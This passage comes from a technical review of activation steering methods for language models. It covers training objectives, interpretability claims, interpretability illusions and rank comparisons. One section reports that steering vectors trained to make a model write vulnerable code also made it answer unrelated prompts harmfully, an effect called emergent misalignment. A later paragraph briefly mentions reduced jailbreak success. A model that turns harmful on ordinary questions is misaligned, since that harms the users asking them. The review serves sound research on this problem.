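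Bao and colleagues suggest that broad traits are easier to steer than specific content. DiffMean worked well for traits such as sycophancy in earlier research but does badly on AxBench's topics. The results of Ding and colleagues suggest that breadth is not the whole explanation, because all eight of their behaviours are broad, yet the same method could succeed on one model and fail on another. The trait studies and AxBench also use different tests, and shifting a multiple-choice answer is much easier than working a topic into an essay.

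Yang and colleagues tested how much steering scores depend on the choice of training examples by training ReFT-r1, RePS and all-layer PSR on five different random sets of 24 examples per concept. On Gemma-2-2B, ReFT-r1 gained 0.103 on average, with a typical standard deviation of 0.063 between sets for the same concept. RePS gained 0.202, with a standard deviation of 0.080, and all-layer PSR gained 0.628, with a standard deviation of 0.119. With this little data, the choice of examples can therefore determine whether a ReFT-r1 vector works at all.

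All these vectors used the steering factor selected for the full 144 examples. A vector trained on fewer examples may need a different factor, so some of the weakness could come from using the wrong factor rather than from a bad direction.

### Misalignment induced by steering

Besides reducing a model's abilities, a steering vector can change its behavior on subjects unrelated to the vector's training. Finetuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to ordinary questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Dunefsky and Cohan found that steering vectors trained to make a model write vulnerable code also led it to respond harmfully to unrelated open-ended prompts.

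They trained their vectors to maximise the probability of a target response, as SSV does, and could train one on a single example. They tested neither ReFT-r1 nor RePS. The language-modelling term in ReFT-r1 has the same weakness, because it rewards any direction that makes the training responses more probable. If those responses are insecure code, a general tendency towards harm may raise their probability as much as a narrow tendency to write such code. Negative examples might help if they included ordinary questions that the model should answer harmlessly, since a vector that activated on them would raise the loss. This would help only while the steering strength depends on the text, and at test time ReFT-r1 steers every text with the same strength.

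AxBench's concepts are mostly harmless subjects, so there is little chance of observing this effect on the benchmark. The suite by Yang and colleagues might also miss it, because it measures compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones, but not the harmful answers a misaligned model can give to harmless questions.

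## What makes a steering vector interpretable

Wu and colleagues write in their abstract that ReFT-r1 has "the interpretability advantages that prompting lacks". Someone who calls a steering vector interpretable may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

| Claim | Meaning | A test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naming | The vector's label fits what activates it and what it promotes | Someone who has seen only the label predicts which new tokens activate the vector and which words it promotes |
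| Detection | The coordinate h·w is high when a text contains the concept | AUROC on texts that the training generator didn't write, compared with a classifier that sees only word counts |
| Mechanism | Steering works through the same internal path that the model uses for the concept | Copy the coordinate from a run where the concept is present, and compare the effect with copying the whole hidden state |
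| Audit | A person can see exactly what the edit changes and can undo it | Reproduce the edit from its description, then switch it off and check that the original outputs return |

### Inspecting and undoing an edit

ReFT-r1 is easy to audit. At test time it adds the same vector aw to every hidden state, so the direction w and the strength a describe the whole edit. Anyone who knows them can subtract aw to recover the original state at that layer. Some rank-1 edits can't be reversed this way. For example, removing the component along w = (0.6, 0.8) turns both (1, 2) and (1.6, 2.8) into (−0.32, 0.24). The original state can't be recovered from the result alone, so the user has to run the model again without the edit.

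Switching off the vector restores the original model, but the text already written with the vector on stays in the context and can still affect what comes next. If the first paragraph of an answer mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, the unsteered model may keep writing about the bridge.

The claim that steering vectors are interpretable because users can audit them is also weak. A random vector can be audited just as easily, and nobody can tell from a vector's 2,304 numbers whether it represents bridges. Auditability also isn't an advantage over prompting, since a user can delete an instruction as easily as a vector and can also read the instruction.

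### What a name should predict

One way to check a vector's name is to list the words the vector promotes. This technique is called unembedding, or the logit lens, and Arad and colleagues used it in their filter for SAE entries.

Wu and colleagues publish two such lists. Both are for vectors that their generator predicted from a description, so they are only indirect evidence about vectors trained on examples. One description covers business terms, especially in entrepreneurship and finance, as well as formatting and coding indicators. The top tokens include "investment", "asset", "financial", "market" and "portfolio", but none of the top ten relates to formatting or code, so "finance" would describe this vector better than its own description does. The lowest-scoring tokens are mostly French words such as "sauvages" and "rapides", which don't suggest an opposite concept that a negative push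 would promote.

The other description is the Chinese title of the *Tao Te Ching*. Its top ten tokens are all forms of the English words "ethical", "moral" and "ethics". These fit, but they would also fit almost any book of moral philosophy. A reader who sees the description first will probably accept both lists. A stricter check would show someone the ten tokens and ask them to pick the right description out of several.

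Unembedding also treats the vector as if it acted directly on the output. But five layers follow layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and a vector added there can work by changing which earlier tokens those layers attend to. The list of tokens from unembedding wouldn't show this effect, so a vector may still be meaningful when its list makes no sense.

Token-level activations also help us interpret a vector, because they show which text it responds to. Consider the text "We walked across the Golden Gate Bridge. It was longer than we expected." Suppose two vectors both give it a score of 5, one because of the token "Bridge" and the other because of the full stops. If that happened on every text about the bridge, the two vectors could have the same AUROC, but the token scores would reveal the difference.

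These scores can also be misread, because a high activation marks where the model holds information, which isn't always the word that supplied it. The hidden state of "It" contains information about earlier words, so a high activation there may be a correct response to the bridge. We can test this by replacing "the Golden Gate Bridge" with "the car park" and checking whether the score on "It" falls.

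Some methods of scoring tokens are uninformative. Wu and colleagues tested two that train a separate classifier on the model's last layer and score each token by the classifier's gradients. Their AUROCs were 0.426 and 0.246, worse than guessing. Both methods sum absolute values, so they measure how sensitive the classifier's output is to a token, but not the direction of the effect. ReFT-r1's token scores are at least the same numbers its detector uses.

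### How much of detection is vocabulary

AxBench's bag-of-words baseline, a classifier that uses only word frequencies, scored close to ReFT-r1 on average (0.914 against 0.938). It scored higher than ReFT-r1 on the concepts for layer 31 of the larger model (0.912 against 0.869).

Word counts are therefore enough for most of the detection task on this data. The hard negatives only partly prevent this. A text about a pupil's suspension from school shares the word "suspension" with texts about suspension bridges, but the words around it are about teachers and parents, which makes it easy to tell apart. To show that a vector detects more than vocabulary, one could test it on texts where a bag-of-words classifier should fail, such as a description of the bridge that never names it or San Francisco, or a text in a language absent from the training data.

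Concepts are also harder to detect in ordinary text than in a balanced test set because most concepts are rare. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the texts about a concept and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 100 texts in 10,000 are about the concept, it flags 90 of them and 990 others, so only 8% of the texts it flags are about the concept. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples per concept, so about 1% of the examples were positive, and measured F1 instead of AUROC. The methods ranked much the same, so ReFT-r1's standing doesn't depend on balanced data. But someone who monitors real text will get far more false positives than they might expect from an AUROC of 0.938.

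### Detecting a concept without controlling it

The linear probe has an AUROC of 0.940 for detection but a steering score of 0.098. A simple example shows how a direction can be excellent for detection and poor for steering. Let the hidden state be (c + 2n, n), where c is the amount of the concept and n is something irrelevant, such as the formality of the text. The direction (1, −2) detects the concept perfectly, because (c + 2n) − 2n = c. Suppose that in the later layers, only the first number affects whether the model writes about the concept. Adding a vector of length 10 along (1, −2) raises that number by only 4.5 and lowers the second by 8.9. Adding a vector of the same length along (1, 0) raises the first number by 10 without changing the second, but (1, 0) is a worse detector because its score also depends on formality.

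A good detector has to cancel everything irrelevant that varies along with the concept, but the part of the vector that does this is useless or harmful when someone adds the vector to a hidden state. This probably doesn't fully explain why the probe steers poorly, but it fits the results for DiffMean, which doesn't try to cancel such variation. DiffMean's steering score of 0.239 is better than the probe's, though still poor.

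More evidence for the gap comes from the ReFT-r1 vectors that Wu and colleagues predicted from descriptions or transferred between the two Gemma models. The table compares these approximations with trained vectors at layer 20 of each model.

| Vector | 2B, AUROC | 2B, steering score | 9B, AUROC | 9B, steering score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained ReFT-r1 | 0.965 | 0.509 | 0.966 | 0.630 |
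| Predicted from a description | 0.945 | 0.415 | 0.965 | 0.466 |
| Transferred from the other model | 0.954 | 0.444 | 0.974 | 0.541 |

The approximations detect concepts about as well as the trained vectors, and in one case slightly better, but their steering scores are 13% to 26% lower. Errors in a vector's direction can evidently weaken steering considerably even when they barely affect detection.

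### A direction that works through a dormant path

ReFT-r1 does reasonably well at both tasks, but this doesn't show that it has found the direction the model uses for the concept. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrated this problem for interchange interventions, which copy part of a hidden state from one run of a model into another.

Their example is a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x) and the output weights (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. Unit 1 is disconnected, because its value never affects the output. Unit 2 is dormant, meaning that it is always zero on real inputs but would affect the output if changed. Unit 3 carries x to the output.

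Suppose the base input is 1, with hidden state (1, 0, 1), and the source input is 5, with hidden state (5, 0, 5). Copying unit 3 from the source gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Copying the coordinate along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, gives the same output. This coordinate is 0.71 in the base state and 3.54 in the source state, so copying it adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

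The output is the same, but the change came through unit 2, which is dormant on real inputs. The direction detects x through the disconnected unit and changes the output through the dormant one. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

ReFT-r1's training does not rule out a mixed direction such as (1, 1, 0). The coordinate along this direction tracks x exactly, and adding the direction raises the output, so it would pass tests of both detection and steering. A joint objective could favour such a mixture when no single part of the hidden state works well for both.

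Makelov and colleagues also looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. They copied hidden values between sentences with the two names in opposite order, trying to make the model choose the wrong name. The table shows how far the right name's lead over the wrong one fell. At 100% there is no lead left, and above that the model scores the wrong name higher on average.

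| What they copied at layer 8 | Inside the MLP | In the residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| One learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

An MLP is the part of a layer that expands each token's hidden state into a longer list of numbers (3,072 here), then multiplies that list by a matrix to bring it back to 768. The matrix therefore maps at least 2,304 independent directions in the longer list to zero, so they have no effect on anything later. Copying the whole MLP state slightly strengthened the right answer, but copying only its component along one learned direction removed nearly half of the preference for that answer. Most of that effect disappeared after removing the part of the direction that the matrix maps to zero, as in the tiny network.

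The residual-stream direction kept nearly all its effect. The researchers also had independent evidence that the residual stream carries the signal. Earlier work had identified the attention heads in GPT-2 that copy the right name into the answer, and the direction that most strongly redirects those heads' attention lowered the model's preference for that name by 111.5%. The researchers conclude that edits to the residual stream are less prone to the illusion. This is encouraging for ReFT-r1, which edits the residual stream.

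A copied coordinate always has a value that some real input produced, whereas ReFT-r1 at a steering factor of 1.6 adds 1.6 times the highest activation in the evaluation texts to every token's coordinate. Almost every edited coordinate therefore exceeds that maximum. Even if the model uses the direction for the concept, steering along it may work partly by triggering responses that ordinary text never triggers.

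### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by training it to have the right effect when copied. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), they reject the word "illusion" and regard the phenomenon as a plain fact about distributed representations.

They mainly argue that the test for the illusion also rejects good explanations. The test removes a direction's disconnected part and checks whether the effect remains. In the tiny network, unit 3 is the direction (0, 0, 1). Its disconnected part is (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0, and the remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they apply the copying formula to the remainder, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would also count unit 3 as an illusion, even though it carries the signal.

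The result of 1.8 depends on using the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define copying along a direction of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of 5, with no loss. This contradicts a footnote in the reply, which claims that rescaling would increase the loss. The reply's broader point still holds for this network, because neither version of the test picks out unit 3. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also leaves a remainder along (0, 2, 1), so it too passes the test after rescaling. Without rescaling, it gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than unit 3's result.

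The network is too small for the test because only one direction in its hidden layer affects the output. GPT-2's MLP has up to 768 such directions, and the test did distinguish the MLP direction from the residual-stream direction there.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction made the model output the wrong name in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 solves the original task 91.6% of the time. They interpret this as a failure to find any structure. The corresponding figure in their own earlier work on a larger model was around 85%. Makelov and colleagues had defended their graded measure by arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, so three parts with this much influence would together change the answer. This argument is reasonable, and an effect of 46.7% from part of a component whose total effect is −8% needs an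 explanation even if the final answer rarely changes.

There is a deeper disagreement about which direction in the tiny network is the right one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer's axes can make (1, 1, 0) look like the carrier and unit 3 look like a mixture. Real inputs produce only states along (1, 0, 1), so copying unit 3 alone, which gives (1, 0, 5), also creates a state that no input produces. The residual stream has no natural axes, so the mechanism claim needs a criterion beyond the direction itself, such as which later parts of the model respond to the edit or whether the edited states resemble real ones.

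The mechanism claim is about what a model does on ordinary text. Such cases may well reveal "latent causal structure", as the reply says, but that structure is what the model could do under an edit.

### When one direction does more than the whole state

In GPT-2's residual stream, the learned direction had a larger effect than copying the entire state (140.7% against 123.6%), even though the state contains that direction. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that this is common and explains where the extra effect comes from.

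In the tiny network, copying everything from the source changes the output from 1 to 5, an effect of 4. Copying only the coordinate along (1, 1, 1) gives (3.67, 2.67, 3.67) and an output of 9, an effect of 8. Copying everything except that coordinate gives an output of −3, an effect of −4. The effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, exactly in a linear network and approximately in others. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect, and this doesn't mean that the part isolates the concept more cleanly.

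Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective. Cross-entropy, the loss used in ordinary language-model training, keeps falling as the effect grows, so DAS moves towards directions with exaggerated effects. On film reviews with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, one direction in the last hidden state before the output had three times as much effect on the answer as replacing the whole input. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Changing only the objective, to a squared error aimed at the effect of replacing the input, largely removed the excess at that last state across fourteen models.

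Deeper in the networks, DAS with cross-entropy outperformed copying the whole state at most of the tested locations. At some of these locations, copying the whole state had no significant effect, and the learned directions worked mostly by changing what later layers attend to. A vector's success at a layer is therefore poor evidence that the model uses that layer for the concept.

They didn't study ReFT-r1, but its language-modelling term is a cross-entropy loss on the response, so the same incentive applies. Users of a steering tool want a large effect, so this isn't a defect for steering, but it means that a high steering score can't support the mechanism claim.

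Their reference suggests a direct test of a ReFT-r1 vector. The model runs twice on the same response text, once with an instruction to mention the bridge and once without. One intervention copies only the coordinate along w from the instructed run into the ordinary one, and another copies the whole hidden state at the same layer and tokens. The test compares how much each raises the probability of the bridge. If copying the coordinate produces much of the whole-state effect without exceeding it, that would be decent evidence for the mechanism claim. Removing w from the instructed run should also make the bridge less likely. AxBench's two tasks include neither comparison.

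### Why the search has to be restricted

DAS and ReFT-r1 both look for a concept along straight directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied what happens without this restriction. Interchange experiments use an alignment map to translate hidden states into the variables of a proposed algorithm, and the general theory doesn't require this map to be linear. They prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm. A successful match is then uninformative, because a sufficiently powerful map can do the computation itself.

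Nobody has a principled way to decide how complex a map between representations and concepts should be allowed to be. ReFT-r1 uses a single vector, which is about as simple as a map can be and leaves little room for computation in the map itself. But this assumes that the model stores each concept as a single direction. If a concept has a more complicated form, the best single direction will only approximate it, however well its label fits.

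The linearity assumption has held up fairly well so far for language models. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), there is no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. The paper also notes that some features of pretrained models are linear but need more than one dimension. A rank-1 vector can capture only part of such a feature.

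### Whether different vectors can do the same thing

If many different vectors produce the same behaviour, we can't tell from the behaviour which one represents the concept. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the observations determine it uniquely. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering vectors are not identifiable.

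The argument uses a linear approximation. For small edits, the change in the model's output scores is roughly αJv, where v is the vector, α its strength, and J the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the hidden state. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then J(v + cv₀) = Jv for any number c, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect under this approximation. In the tiny network, J is (0, 2, 1), so adding any multiple of (1, 0, 0) to a steering vector does not change its effect.

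The mathematics is sound, but it requires a v₀ that has no effect on later layers for any prompt, and the experiments don't show that real models have many such vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, such as formality and politeness, using the difference of means from 50 pairs of prompts. They then added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 and measured the trait in the outputs with automatic classifiers. The average difference was 0.119 standard deviations for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, both below 0.2, the usual threshold for a negligible effect.

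How much this means depends on the length of the original vector, which the paper doesn't give for this test. Adding a vector of length 1 to one of length 10 turns the longer vector by less than 6 degrees. In an appendix test with matched lengths, the outputs changed a lot, so the added directions do affect the models. The added vector shifted Qwen's next-token scores by 85% to 105% as much as the steering itself had, and Llama's by 54% to 84%.

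The paper treats it as reassuring that replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length shifted the scores more than adding a perpendicular vector did. For Qwen, the shift from adding was 0.67 to 0.73 times the shift from replacing. Simple geometry predicts about 0.71, since replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves the hidden state √2 times as far as adding the perpendicular vector does. The comparison is therefore no evidence that the added directions are special.

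The paper's most striking case is a pair of sentiment vectors for Llama that gave similar classifier scores despite pointing in largely opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54). The vectors may be equivalent, as the paper concludes, or neither may have changed the sentiment much.

They also estimate how many directions are inert from how little the hidden states vary along them over 200 prompts. If each prompt supplied one hidden state, as their notation suggests, the states can vary along at most 199 directions in any model. More importantly, a direction along which hidden states don't vary may be dormant, like unit 2 in the tiny network, rather than disconnected. Pushing along it could then have a large effect. They acknowledge that they haven't verified that their estimate matches the directions that have no effect on the output.

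So the experiments support the narrower conclusion that a trait classifier is too coarse to distinguish some rather different vectors. A judge that gives scores of 0, 1 or 2 is probably too coarse as well. A good steering score therefore doesn't establish that the concept has a unique direction.

ReFT-r1's joint training reduces the ambiguity in one respect. Adding a disconnected component to w would have no direct effect on steering, but it would change every activation h·w, and with it the size of the push during training. A random component of this kind would therefore hurt the vector's performance. The vector can still contain one that happens to track the concept, as in the mixture described by Makelov and colleagues.

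### Training for faithfulness

Some researchers have tried to build faithfulness into training. One method, concept distributed alignment search (Concept DAS), adapts DAS to steering. Ordinary DAS, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), compares the model's output after a swap with the output of a proposed algorithm. Concept DAS replaces the algorithm's output with the model's own predictions, as Yuntai Bao explains in *Concept Distributed Alignment Search for Faithful Representation Steering* (2026).

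The method runs the model on an ordinary prompt b and on a second prompt c, which for steering includes an instruction to express the concept. It copies the coordinates in a learned subspace from the second run into the first. For a response y, the main term of the loss is

(1/|y|) Σₖ JS( p(· | y₍before k₎, b; edited) ‖ p(· | y₍before k₎, c) ).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is 0 if they are identical and at most about 0.69. So the edited model has to predict the next token as the instructed model would at every position in the response.

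Concept DAS penalises edits that overshoot the instructed model's probabilities, while the language-modelling objective can reward them. Suppose the instructed model gives "Golden" a probability of 0.3 at some position, and the response does continue with "Golden". An edit that raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.9 lowers the language-modelling loss from 1.20 to 0.11, but raises the Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0 to about 0.21 (treating all other tokens as one). The responses come from another model, but Concept DAS uses them only as context for each prediction, so its loss doesn't directly reward copying their style. Heyman and Vandeputte's imitation objective has a similar aim but matches hidden states instead of output probabilities.

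In the same post, Bao reports that conference reviewers pointed out a conceptual mistake. He had first presented Concept DAS as a way to find where a model holds a variable, and now regards it only as a steering method. The problem arises with multiple-choice questions, which a model might answer by finding the position of the right option and then looking up its letter. Suppose the base question has options A to D, and the source question has options E to H, with the second one, F, correct. Copying only the position should make the model answer B. But the source run gives B hardly any probability because B isn't among its options, so training the edit to match those predictions can't make the model produce B. DAS can learn this edit because B is supplied as a training label.

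He tested this on Gemma-2-2B with a public benchmark for locating variables. The table shows the percentage of cases, averaged over all layers, in which the edited model gave the answer that the proposed algorithm predicts. The figures for DAS and copying the whole state come from the benchmark's publication.

| Variable and task | Concept DAS | DAS | Whole state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer letter, MCQA questions | 89 | 95 | 61 |
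| Answer letter, ARC questions | 93 | 88 | 63 |
| Answer position, MCQA questions | 63 | 77 | 44 |
| Answer position, ARC questions | 42 | 76 | 43 |
| Carried digit in two-digit addition | 27 | 31 | 29 |

Concept DAS does about as well as DAS on the answer letter, which is the model's output, but clearly worse on the answer's position, which is an intermediate step. No method does well on the carried digit. Like the answer letter, AxBench's concepts are properties of the text the model writes.

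The results for the answer letter also show the warning sign that Tanyel and Ayvaz describe. The correct result of the swap is the source question's own answer, so copying the whole state should work at least as well as copying part of it. Yet Concept DAS averages about 30 points more than copying the whole state, so at some layers it must produce the right letter where copying the whole state fails.

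A likely reason is that Concept DAS trains its edit to match the output of the whole source run, but the state at one layer and token may contribute only part of that output, or none of it. The edit then has to produce the rest through some other mechanism. Matching the model's own predictions prevents a vector from overshooting them, but it doesn't ensure that the vector produces them through the mechanism the model would have used.

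*Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* (2025) also presents its method as faithful. It reports fewer successful jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), including from attacks unlike those in training, with little loss of performance in mathematics and coding. These behavioural results are useful for safety, but a vector could also achieve them through a dormant path.

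## Whether stronger steering costs interpretability

The argument that stronger steering costs interpretability has two premises:

1. A more flexible edit steers better.
2. A more flexible edit is harder to name, read and check.

The two premises imply that stronger steering reduces interpretability only if both hold for the same kind of flexibility. An edit can gain flexibility by moving hidden states along more directions, acting at more layers, or adapting its strength or direction to the text.

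AxBench results make the first premise plausible for some of these. The PSR model that edits every layer and sets its strength for each token beat the single-layer versions, and the network by Sun and colleagues steered best when it computed a new vector for each prompt. But neither method raises the rank of the edit at any one layer, and the evidence that higher rank helps is much weaker.

### Comparing ranks

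Wu, Yu and colleagues used the RePS objective to train rank-4 edits as well as vectors, with these steering scores:

| Edit | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vector, rank 1 | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |

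Both rank-4 edits do much better than the vector at layer 20 of the smallest model, and LoReFT also does better at layer 31 of the 9B model. On the two Gemma-3 models, the vector does much better than both edits.

LoReFT's wins may come more from the layers it edits than from its rank. The vector edits only the layer named in the column. LoReFT always edits layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 of the 2B model and layers 12, 20, 31 and 39 of the 9B model, so its two columns for each model differ only in their concepts. LoReFT beats the vector only in the later-layer columns, where vectors steer worst. In the earlier-layer columns, the vector ties with LoReFT on the 2B model and beats it on the 9B model.

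LoReFT also edits only the first five and last five tokens of the prompt, while the vector edits every token. If LoReFT's effect fades as the response gets longer, this could hurt it on the Gemma-3 models, where responses can run to 768 tokens. But the prompt-only vector by Bao and colleagues scored 0.905 on the 9B model with four edited tokens, so editing few tokens doesn't rule out strong steering.

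Poor tuning is another possible reason for the low Gemma-3 scores. The search tried seven layers for the vector but only one set of four layers for the rank-4 edits. Wu, Yu and colleagues write that LoRA and LoReFT needed lower learning rates on these models and list values from 0.001 to 0.01, but the final learning rate for LoReFT on the 12B model is 0.04. They also say they left LoReFT out for the 27B model because tuning it would take too many runs, yet the results include scores for it. The 0.436 is therefore weak evidence against higher rank. LoRA's 0.982 is somewhat better evidence because its learning rate was one of the listed values, although it was the lowest.

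A cleaner test would change little besides the rank. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) trained DiReFT and LoRA at three ranks on ten tasks, such as translating text or writing C++ without being asked to. They used ten training examples per task and applied the edits at every layer. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Model | DiReFT, rank 1 | DiReFT, rank 4 | DiReFT, rank 8 | LoRA, rank 1 | LoRA, rank 4 | LoRA, rank 8 |
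| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65.1 | 55.6 | 56.8 | 62.4 | 67.9 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8 | 80.8 | 80.1 | 78.8 | 84.2 | 79.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7 | 72.1 | 73.1 | 82.9 | 76.4 | 83.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 | 77.9 | 81.6 | 76.3 |

Raising the rank didn't consistently help, and it lowered DiReFT's accuracy on the largest model by 18 to 21 points. A rank-4 edit can reproduce any rank-1 edit by leaving three directions unused, so the best rank-4 edit fits the training examples at least as well as the best rank-1 edit. The first premise is therefore true of what the edits can express. But training may not find the best edit, and with ten examples, an edit that fits them more closely can do worse on new prompts.

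More flexibility should help most when a model doesn't store a concept along a single direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) distinguishes between concepts that a linear readout can recover from a hidden state and concepts that only a nonlinear readout can recover. Across 24 concept families, difference-of-means steering worked better when the linear readout did. For concepts that need a nonlinear readout, the paper suggests that nonlinear methods could work where a difference of means fails. Raising LoReFT's rank wouldn't make its edit nonlinear, because at any rank the edit is a linear function of the hidden state plus a constant.

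The same paper explains the steering effect by projecting the vector through the model's output matrix. Researchers use the same projection to list the words a vector promotes. If the explanation is right, vectors that steer more strongly should tend to have clearer word lists and so be easier to name.

### A subspace used as a filter

A subspace can also help to find a better single vector. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, compute such a subspace without gradient training. They need hidden states for the target concept and for several other concepts, averaged over the tokens of each text. The steps are:

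1. Take the mean for each concept, average these means, and subtract the result from every hidden state. The target concept's mean is now its displacement δ from the common centre.
2. For each concept, compute the scatter matrix S, the average of hhᵀ over its centred hidden states. For a unit direction u, the number uᵀSu is the concept's mean squared coordinate along u.
3. Compute A = S(target) − r · (average S of the other concepts), where the weight r sets how strongly to avoid variation in the other concepts.
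4. Take the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues. Along these directions, the target's hidden states extend far from the centre compared with those of the other concepts.
5. Project δ onto the subspace that these eigenvectors span, and steer with the result.

For example, let the first coordinate represent the concept and the second represent the topic of the text. Let δ = (1, 1), so a steering vector along δ would be 45 degrees from the concept axis. Suppose the target's scatter matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the other concepts vary almost entirely by topic, with a mean square of 4. For r = 1, A has rows (2, 1) and (1, −2), and its top eigenvector, (0.97, 0.23), is 13 degrees from the concept axis. For r = 5, the angle falls to 3 degrees.

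The edit adds one vector to the hidden state for any value of k, so its rank is always 1. Tuning selected k = 1 for 16 of the 50 AxBench concepts on Gemma-2-9B and for 17 on Llama-3.1-8B. The method's success therefore does not support using higher-rank edits.

On Gemma-2-9B, these vectors scored 0.84 on AxBench, compared with 0.48 for a difference of means, 0.53 for the best of the six competing steering methods, and 1.03 for prompting. Part of the gain came from tuning k and r for each concept, but with k = 32 and r = 1 for every concept, the vectors scored 0.70, which is still above the other steering methods. Xenos and colleagues didn't compare their vectors with ReFT-r1 or RePS, and they used a different judge, so the 0.84 doesn't show how the method would rank against trained vectors.

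A separate experiment used ten concepts whose training sets drew about 90% of their examples from one group of topics. The score of the unfiltered displacement δ fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and its cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.849, so labeling that vector with its concept's name would be mostly wrong. Filtering lowered the cosine similarity to 0.071 and raised the score to 0.543, so here it improved both the steering and the fit between the vector and its name.

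The words that the vectors promote support the same conclusion, at least in the two examples that Xenos and colleagues show. For a concept about dates in program code, the difference-of-means vector's top words were "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", while the filtered vector's were pieces of code for handling dates and times. Xenos and colleagues suggest that their vectors might also work as monitors, but leave this for later evaluation.

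### A fixed direction with a changing strength

Contextual linear activation steering (CLAS), the method that Hsu and colleagues propose, keeps the direction fixed and lets the strength depend on the hidden state. At each layer, the edit is

h + (c·h + b)d.

The unit vector d comes from a probe trained on 50 to 200 prompts, half of which contain the concept. In the main version, the probe is a recursive feature machine, which is a nonlinear classifier, and d is the direction to which the classifier's output is most sensitive. Training then fits the sensing vector c and the number b to ten pairs of a prompt and a desired response, using the language-modelling objective, while d and the model stay frozen.

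The same vector d can promote a concept on one token and suppress it on the next, because the sign of the steering strength depends on the hidden state. Suppose d = (0.6, 0.8), c = (1, −0.5) and b = 0.5. For the hidden state (1, 2), the strength is 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the edit adds (0.3, 0.4). For (−2, 1), the strength is −2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −2, so the edit subtracts (1.2, 1.6).

Hsu and colleagues tested CLAS on eleven tasks, with 50 test prompts each. On Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 83.6%, compared with 73.8% for the same directions at a fixed strength, and it also improved on fixed strength in the other three models. Across the four models, accuracy rose from 42% to 76% on step-by-step arithmetic, barely changed for positive sentiment (86.0% to 87.5%), and fell for elaborate vocabulary (81.8% to 77.0%). A fixed strength seems sufficient for a uniform style, but tasks with distinct steps seem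 to need more control.

In another test, the model had to write a negative and a positive version of a document in one response, then copy the original exactly. CLAS did this with a single sentiment direction per layer. Steering with a fixed strength could not, because it pushes the whole response toward the same sentiment.

Of the four senses of interpretability, detection survives best. CLAS doesn't alter d, so d detects the concept as well as it did before.

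Auditing gets harder. With ReFT-r1, one vector and one number describe the whole edit at test time. With CLAS, an auditor also needs c and b at every layer, and can't know the strength until the text exists. The edit is still reversible. If h′ is the edited state, then

c·h = (c·h′ − b(c·d)) / (1 + c·d),

which gives the strength to subtract, unless c·d = −1. An auditor can also record the strength at each token, which shows where the model received a push and in which direction.

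Stronger steering hurts the ability to name directions more than it first appears. Hsu and colleagues replaced the direction d with a random one at each layer and trained only c and b. The table shows the accuracy gain over the unsteered model in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

| Task | Probe direction, fixed strength | Random direction, fixed strength | Probe direction, CLAS | Random direction, CLAS |
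| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step-by-step arithmetic | 18.0 | −2.0 | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| Translation | 25.5 | 1.8 | 47.3 | 55.8 |
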